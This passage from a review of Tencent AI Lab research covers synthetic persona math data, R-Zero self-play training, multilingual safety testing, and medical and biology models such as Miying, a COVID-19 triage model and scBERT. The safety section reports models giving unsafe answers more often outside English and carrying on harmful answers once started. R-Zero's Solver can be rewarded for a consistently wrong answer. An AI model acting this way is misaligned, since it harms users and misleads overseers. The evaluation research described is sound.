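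For the mathematics experiment, GPT-4 wrote one problem for each of 1.09 million personas and GPT-4o solved them. The researchers held back 20,000 problems for testing and used the other 1.07 million to train Qwen2-7B, a small model from Alibaba. The trained model solved 64.9% of the 5,000 competition problems in the MATH test set, about the same as an early 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo (64.5%). Alibaba's instruction-trained version of Qwen2-7B scored 49.6% in published results, though Alibaba may have tested it differently. Two mathematics experts checked 200 of the harder generated problems and found seven invalid.

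The experiment shows that generated problems can teach a small model a lot of mathematics, but it does not show how much the personas contributed. Measuring their contribution would require training the same model on a million problems written without personas. Much of the gain may have come from GPT-4o's worked solutions. Ge and colleagues warned that their method could let others copy a leading model's abilities by collecting its answers on a large scale.

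Companies have since adapted the idea. *NeMo Data Designer* (2026) describes Nvidia's personas, which draw on census and other official statistics to match a real population. Personas built from web text won't necessarily include different groups in the right proportions, which matters for uses such as testing how a product treats those groups. The Japanese company NTT DATA used Nvidia's Japanese personas to expand 450 legal examples into more than 138,000. Training on them raised its model's accuracy on questions from 15.3% to 79.3%.

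### A model that sets its own problems

The persona method still depends on a stronger model to write and solve the problems. In *R-Zero*, Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025) tried to avoid this with a form of self-play. They made two copies of the same model, a Challenger that writes mathematics problems and a Solver that answers them. Each round has three steps.

1. The Challenger learns to write problems of the right difficulty. The Solver answers each problem ten times, and p is the share of answers that match the most common one. The Challenger's reward is 1 − 2|p − ½|, minus a penalty for resembling other problems in the same batch. Before the penalty, a problem on which five of the ten answers agree earns 1, and one on which nine agree earns 0.2.
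2. The Challenger writes 8,000 problems. The researchers keep those on which between three and seven of the Solver's ten answers agree, and treat the most common answer as correct.
3. The Solver trains on these problems. It receives a reward of 1 for giving the most common answer and 0 for any other.

The Challenger targets problems of medium difficulty because of how the training algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), uses rewards. GRPO is related to the PPO algorithm used for Juewu, but it scores each answer relative to other answers to the same problem. It takes an answer's reward, subtracts the group's average and divides by the group's standard deviation. If every answer earns the same reward, every difference from the average is zero and the model learns nothing from the rewards. Problems that the Solver gets right about half the time give the clearest comparison.

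The earlier *Absolute Zero* (2025) also had a model set its own tasks, but these were coding tasks, and running the code showed whether an answer worked. R-Zero needs no such check, so in principle it suits more subjects. But without an outside source of truth, its Solver can earn a reward for a wrong answer if it makes the same mistake often enough. Go and Honor of Kings avoid this problem because their rules decide who has won, however badly both sides play.

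The method still improved scores for a while. Three rounds raised the average score of Qwen3-4B-Base on seven mathematics tests from 42.6% to 49.1% (49.9% in another of the paper's tables). Most of the gain came in the first round. Training the Solver on problems from an untrained Challenger raised the average only to 45.0%, so teaching the Challenger to write suitable problems helped. The larger Qwen3-8B-Base gained about five points.

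The effect outside mathematics is harder to determine. The abstract of *R-Zero* reports that the 4B model gained 7.54 points on general reasoning, but the paper's website shows that this average includes the mathematics score. In the conference version, the model gained 4.8 points on the three general tests alone, from 26.3% to 31.2%. The untrained model's score on one of them, MMLU-Pro, is 37.4% on the website and 50.6% in the conference table. That difference is larger than the reported gain, so the result depends a lot on how the researchers tested the starting model.

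The improvement also stopped quickly. The 4B model's mathematics score fell to 46.5% after a fourth round, and a version with 0.6 billion parameters peaked after the first. One likely reason is that harder problems made the Solver's most common answer less reliable. Huang and colleagues used GPT-4o's answers as the standard and found that 79% of the training answers were correct in the first round and 63% in the third.

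Wrong training answers do not fully explain the decline. In a second check, with Google's Gemini as the standard, the smallest model began to decline after a round in which about 71% of its answers were correct, while the 4B model was still improving with only 49% correct. The researchers suggested that models trained entirely on their own output may also lose variety or reinforce their own biases. *R-Diverse*, a later paper on the same kind of training, supports the loss of variety as an explanation. It found that problems could look varied while repeating the same underlying patterns. R-Zero's penalty compares problems only within a batch, so old types of problem can return in later rounds.

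R-Zero may be more useful as preparation for ordinary training. When the researchers trained the 4B model on problems with human-supplied answers after R-Zero, it scored 2.35 points higher than a model trained on those problems alone. The 8B model gained 3.69 points. Huang told VentureBeat that the work was a proof of concept and that lasting improvement without a plateau remained "a significant hurdle". *LongZero* (2026) lists R-Zero among methods in which models set their own tasks, and cites extensions of this approach to games and to agents, which are models that carry out tasks in several steps.

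### Safety in different languages and during an answer

Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests and avoid harmful advice. If most of that training is in English, it may work less well in other languages. *All Languages Matter* (2023) introduced XSafety, a set of safety tests in ten languages, to measure the difference.

*Testing and Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2024) reports XSafety results for four widely used models. In every comparison, the models gave unsafe answers more often in other languages than in English. ChatGPT was the safest of the four, but it too was clearly less safe outside English. In one example, a model answered safely in English, but in Chinese it called money and power the signs of a person's success. This is much milder than giving instructions for a crime, so an overall rate of unsafe answers does not measure how often models give dangerous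 ones.

*All Languages Matter* also tested a change to the prompt, the text given to the model with the question. The change reduced ChatGPT's unsafe answers to non-English questions by 42%. Such a large improvement without retraining suggests that the model already had some of the ability it needed but did not apply it reliably in every language. More than half of the unsafe answers remained, however, and the researchers still recommended safety training in each language. The figures are for models from 2023 and are weak evidence of how large the gap is now. The method is still useful, and developers could include the same comparison in their safety reports, such as Tencent's evaluation card for Hy4.

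*Refuse Whenever You Feel Unsafe* (2024) addresses a weakness that can occur in any language. A model that has learned to refuse only in its opening words may continue a harmful answer once it has started one, because each new token depends on the ones before it. The paper proposes training models to break off and refuse partway through an answer, which helps when a request looks harmless at first and the danger becomes clear only as the answer develops.

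## Medical and biological studies

Most of the lab's medical and biological work was never tested to see whether patients do better because their doctors used it. That test is harder to pass than those in Go or mathematics, where a match has a winner and a problem has an answer.

### Tencent Miying

Tencent announced Miying, its first medical AI product, in August 2017. Marbridge Daily's *Tencent Launches AI Medical Imaging Product* (2017) lists cancers of the oesophagus, lung, cervix and breast among Miying's targets, along with diabetic retinopathy (retinal damage caused by diabetes). Tencent's Internet+ division led the project and drew on AI Lab, Youtu Lab and the company's architecture platform department, according to 环球网's *腾讯觅影”四川联合实验室揭牌 攻坚肺结节早癌筛查* (2017), although The Heart of Machines credits AI Lab with Miying.

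The first system was for oesophageal cancer. A set of Tencent slides, *腾讯人工智能技术在医疗领域的应用* (杨, 2017), describes three networks that run in sequence. The first discards images that do not show the oesophagus, the second detects abnormal tissue, and the third distinguishes cancer from inflammation. Most of the training images were labelled only as a whole, with no outline of the tumour, so the developers cut each image into patches, knowing that at least one patch from a cancer image must show cancer. They later added a few images with exact outlines.

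The slides give an accuracy of over 90% but do not describe how it was tested. At the launch, Yicai Global's *Tencent Releases AI Medical Imaging Product with 90% Accuracy* (2017) reported the 90% alongside a detection rate of under 10% for early oesophageal cancer in China. The two figures measure different things, since the national rate probably depends heavily on how few people have an endoscopy in time, whereas Miying only reads images that a doctor has already taken. The president of a Shenzhen hospital that supplied data told CGTN's *Medical Diagnosis of the Future* that 90% was roughly the level of human doctors.

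Even if the 90% figure were correct, the system would produce many false alarms. Suppose it correctly identifies 90% of people with cancer and 90% of people without it, and a hospital screens 1,000 people, 10 of whom have cancer. The system would detect nine of the ten cases but also flag 99 people without cancer, so only one in twelve flagged people would have the disease.

Tencent gave more detail about lung cancer, but that system was Youtu Lab's. On 855 patients with pathology results and follow-up records, it correctly identified 84.4% of early cancers and 85.0% of benign cases. In a separate comparison it identified 96% of early cancers, while more than 20 hospital doctors averaged 77.9%. The slides do not give the number of cases in that comparison. The system scored much higher there than on the 855 patients, which suggests that the cases were easier or that there were few of them.

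The oesophageal system went into early testing at a hospital in Shenzhen's Nanshan district. Cheng Chunsheng, a gastroenterologist there, told Xinhua (*Tech giants tap into AI healthcare market*, 2018) that doctors no longer had to search more than 1,000 pictures for signs of the disease. Tencent's charitable foundation helped organise a screening programme in the city of Jieyang in December 2017, according to JMAI Editorial Office's *Building chain of medical AI innovations* (2018). The World Economic Forum (2019) still described Miying as undergoing clinical validation, and Tencent still reported 90% accuracy for oesophageal cancer.

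By November 2023 Tencent Healthcare had regulatory approval for pneumonia, glaucoma and colon polyp software as Class III devices, China's highest-risk category, according to China Daily (2023). The list does not include oesophageal cancer. The polyp software marks suspicious areas on the live endoscope video, and the doctor makes the diagnosis (CCFDIE, *Computer-aided Detection Software for Electronic Endoscope for Colon Polyps Approved for Marketing*, 2023).

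AI Lab has a clearer claim to a smart microscope that China's regulator registered in 2020. The microscope analyses tissue while a pathologist looks at it and combines cell counts from different parts of the slide. Liao (2020) reports in *Tencent- Developed First Chinese Smart Microscope Gets Nod for Clinical Use* that Sunny Optical supplied the hardware and the testing company KingMed contributed knowledge of pathology.

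### Predicting critical illness from COVID-19

In early 2020, about 6.5% of COVID-19 patients suddenly became critically ill, and about half of those died. Researchers from AI Lab worked with the respiratory specialist Zhong Nanshan and doctors at several hospitals on a model to identify these patients at admission. *Early triage of critically ill COVID-19 patients using deep learning* (Liang, Yao and colleagues, 2020) describes how they built and tested the model.

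China's National Health Commission had asked all 1,855 hospitals designated for COVID-19 to submit records. The researchers used the records of 1,590 patients from 575 medical centres, covering cases up to 31 January 2020. Of these, 131 became critically ill, which the researchers defined as entering intensive care, needing invasive ventilation or dying.

They started with 74 facts recorded at admission and used a statistical method called LASSO, which shrinks the weights of less useful variables to zero. This left ten inputs:

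- age, shortness of breath and abnormalities on a chest X-ray
- chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a history of cancer and the number of other illnesses
- four blood measurements: the ratio of neutrophils to lymphocytes (two kinds of white blood cell), lactate dehydrogenase, direct bilirubin and creatine kinase

More than half of the patients lacked at least one of these values, and the researchers filled the gaps with statistical estimates.

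The usual tool for such data is the Cox model, which estimates how quickly an event will happen to different people. It gives a patient's risk at time t as

h₀(t) × exp(b₁x₁ + … + b₁₀x₁₀)

where h₀(t) is a baseline risk that all patients share, the x's are the patient's ten values and the b's are weights. The weighted sum is a limitation, because a high blood measurement adds the same amount whether the patient is 30 or 80.

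A small neural network can represent such combinations. Liang and colleagues trained one to turn the same ten values into a single risk score, s(x). For each patient i who became critically ill, the error to reduce was

log Σⱼ exp(s(xⱼ)) − s(xᵢ)

where j runs over the patients with later recorded times. Reducing it pushes the score of the patient who deteriorated above the scores of those who had not yet done so. The researchers then added s(x) to a Cox model as an eleventh input, so the final prediction combined the simple weighted sum with the network's score.

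The researchers measured the result with the concordance index, or C-index, which is the share of comparable pairs of patients that a model ranks in the right order. Two patients who both stay well do not form a comparable pair. Suppose patient A becomes critically ill on day 3, patient B on day 8, and patient C is still well on day 30. If a model gives them risk scores of 0.9, 0.3 and 0.5, it correctly ranks A above both B and C but wrongly ranks C above B. Two of the three pairs are right, so the C-index is 0.67. Random scores would average 0.5. The index depends only on the order of the predicted risks, so halving all of them would not change it.

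On patients held out from the original group, the combined model had a C-index of 0.894, compared with 0.876 for an ordinary Cox model. The researchers report that this small advantage is statistically significant. Most of the predictive power evidently came from the ten inputs, and the neural network added a little.

The team then carried out external validation, testing the model on patients from hospitals outside the training data.

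| Patients from | Number | Critically ill | C-index (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wuhan | 940 | 94 | 0.878 (0.852–0.903) |
| Elsewhere in Hubei province | 380 | 9 | 0.769 (0.556–0.966) |
| Guangdong province | 73 | 3 | 0.967 (0.906–1.000) |

The abstract gives higher figures, 0.890 for Wuhan and 0.852 for Hubei. It presents them as covering all 1,393 patients, but they exclude 214 people with several missing values. The exclusion matters because a hospital with incomplete records still has to decide whom to treat first.

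Only the Wuhan result is precise. The Hubei interval runs from little better than chance to nearly perfect, and the Guangdong result is based on only three critically ill patients. The model also sorted patients into low-, medium- and high-risk groups. It put only two of the 106 critically ill patients in the low-risk group, both of them from Hubei. The high-risk group included 81% of the critically ill patients in Wuhan but only four of the nine in Hubei.

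Seven months later, Liang, Yao and colleagues (2021) published a correction, *Addendum*, acknowledging that they had not cited their earlier risk score, COVID-GRAM, which they had built from the same 1,590 patients with a simpler statistical method. They recommended the newer model because it also predicts when a patient will deteriorate and includes a way to handle missing data. But they did not report a direct comparison of the two, so it is unclear whether a doctor already using COVID-GRAM would have gained much accuracy by switching.

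### Labelling cells with scBERT

The lab's biology group also tried applying language-model methods to cells. Most cells in a body carry the same genes but use different ones. Single-cell RNA sequencing measures gene activity by counting the RNA copies of each gene. Biologists then have to identify each cell's type, often by looking for genes known to mark particular types.

scBERT, which Yang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *scBERT as a large-scale pretrained deep language model for cell type annotation*, introduced, automates this. It follows BERT, a language model that learns by filling in hidden words. In scBERT, a cell takes the place of a sentence and its genes take the place of words. The method has three main steps.

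1. The researchers sort each gene's activity into one of a few levels, and each level becomes a token. The model also receives a representation of the gene itself, based on which genes tend to be active together.
2. They hide some of the activity values and train the model to predict them from the rest. This pretraining needs no cell-type labels, so they could use more than a million cells from a public database.
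3. They train the model further on a smaller set of cells with known types.

A cell's record is much longer than an ordinary sentence, so scBERT uses a design called the Performer. It approximates the usual comparison of every token with every other token, with less computation.

Yang and colleagues compared scBERT with established tools such as Seurat, SingleR and SciBet. On each of nine datasets, they trained on four-fifths of the cells and tested on the rest, repeating this five times so that every cell was tested once. They also tested the model across pancreas datasets from different sequencing technologies, which is harder because each technology distorts the measurements differently. They reported that scBERT performed best overall and could also recognise cell types absent from its training data.

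Outside researchers soon repeated the work. One was Jesper Tegnér, a computational biologist at the Saudi university KAUST who had reviewed the original paper for the journal. He worked on *Reusability report* (Khan, Maillo and colleagues, 2023) and told KAUST that the team did better than the original study by adding some techniques.

Boiarsky, Singh and colleagues were more critical in *Deeper evaluation of a single-cell foundation model*. They reproduced the original results but found that logistic regression, a decades-old method that gives each gene a weight and adds up the weighted values, could match scBERT at labelling known cell types. They also questioned whether pretraining improved the labels. An earlier version of the work, *A Deep Dive into Single-Cell RNA Sequencing Foundation Models* (Boiarsky, 2023), showed that scBERT's results could depend on training settings and on its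 random starting weights, so a small advantage over another method may be partly due to chance.

In *Reply to*, published in December 2024, the developers Yang, Wang and colleagues argued that logistic regression has to assign every cell to a type from its training data, while scBERT can label an unfamiliar cell "unknown" when its confidence is low. A user could set a similar confidence threshold for logistic regression, but the developers pointed out that simple models often make wrong predictions with high confidence on unfamiliar data. They wrote that in tests on new cell types, logistic regression had almost zero accuracy and scBERT did well.

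This is a good reason to use scBERT to look for new cell types. The criticism still applies to known types, where a method that needs far less computation may do just as well.

Researchers still include scBERT in comparisons, though it is now one of the older models of its kind. *A unified framework enables accessible deployment and comprehensive benchmarking* found that scBERT's public code had no complete process for producing cell representations or for training on new labels, so the benchmark's developers had to write the missing parts and fix bugs.

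### Protein and antibody structure

tFold predicts the three-dimensional structure of a protein from its sequence of amino acids. Its antibody version, tFold-Ab, addresses a weakness of general tools such as DeepMind's AlphaFold. These compare a protein with related sequences to find positions that evolved together, which are often close to each other in the folded protein. This works poorly for antibodies, whose binding regions vary greatly from one antibody to the next.

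*A Survey of Generative AI for de novo Drug Design* (2024) rates tFold-Ab as comparable in performance to IgFold, a specialised tool that uses a language model trained on antibody sequences. tFold-Ab predicts the position of every atom more efficiently because it relies less on separate software to finish the structure. The comparison predates AlphaFold 3, which came out in May 2024 and also predicts how proteins fit together with other molecules, so the comparison is weak evidence of how tFold compares with current tools. An accurate structure can help drug designers, but they still need experiments to find out whether an antibody binds its target and is safe.

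### Evidence of benefit to patients

Outsiders cannot check a company's accuracy figure unless they know which patients it describes. Benchmarks such as those for scBERT and tFold let everyone test on the same data, but they measure performance on a technical task. The COVID-19 study came closer to medical practice because it used real patients and outside hospitals. It was retrospective, so doctors had already treated the patients and the model could not affect their care.

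Researchers can test a model further by running it on current patients without showing doctors the output. *An artificial intelligence system for predicting the deterioration of COVID-19 patients* describes how researchers at New York University did this with a different COVID-19 model during the first wave. This tests whether predictions remain accurate under hospital conditions, but measuring the effect on care requires a prospective trial in which some doctors use the system and others do not.

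An accurate system can still show no clear overall benefit in such a trial. Xu, He and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial intelligence‐assisted colonoscopy*, tested a polyp detector unrelated to Tencent's. In earlier tests, it had found 81.9% of polyps and correctly classified 98.4% of images without polyps. The researchers randomly assigned patients to colonoscopy with or without the detector and analysed 2,352 of them. Doctors found at least one polyp in 38.8% of patients when they used the detector and 36.2% when they did not, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The detector did help them find more very small and flat polyps.

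Other trials have had better results. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Versus Standard Colonoscopy* pooled 12 of them and found that AI raised the odds of finding a polyp by 31%. If doctors found polyps in 36.2% of patients without AI, that would mean finding them in about 43% with it. The trials varied widely, and finding more polyps is only a step towards preventing cancer.

Tencent Healthcare's products came closest to this standard. China Daily reports that in clinical trials the colon software raised doctors' polyp detection rate by more than 20%, and the glaucoma software cut missed diagnoses by 20%. It does not describe the trials or specify whether these are relative changes. If the colon figure is relative, it is close to the pooled result. But AI Lab's contribution to these products is unclear. No published trial appears to show that the lab's own COVID-19 model, microscope, scBERT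 or tFold improved patients' health.
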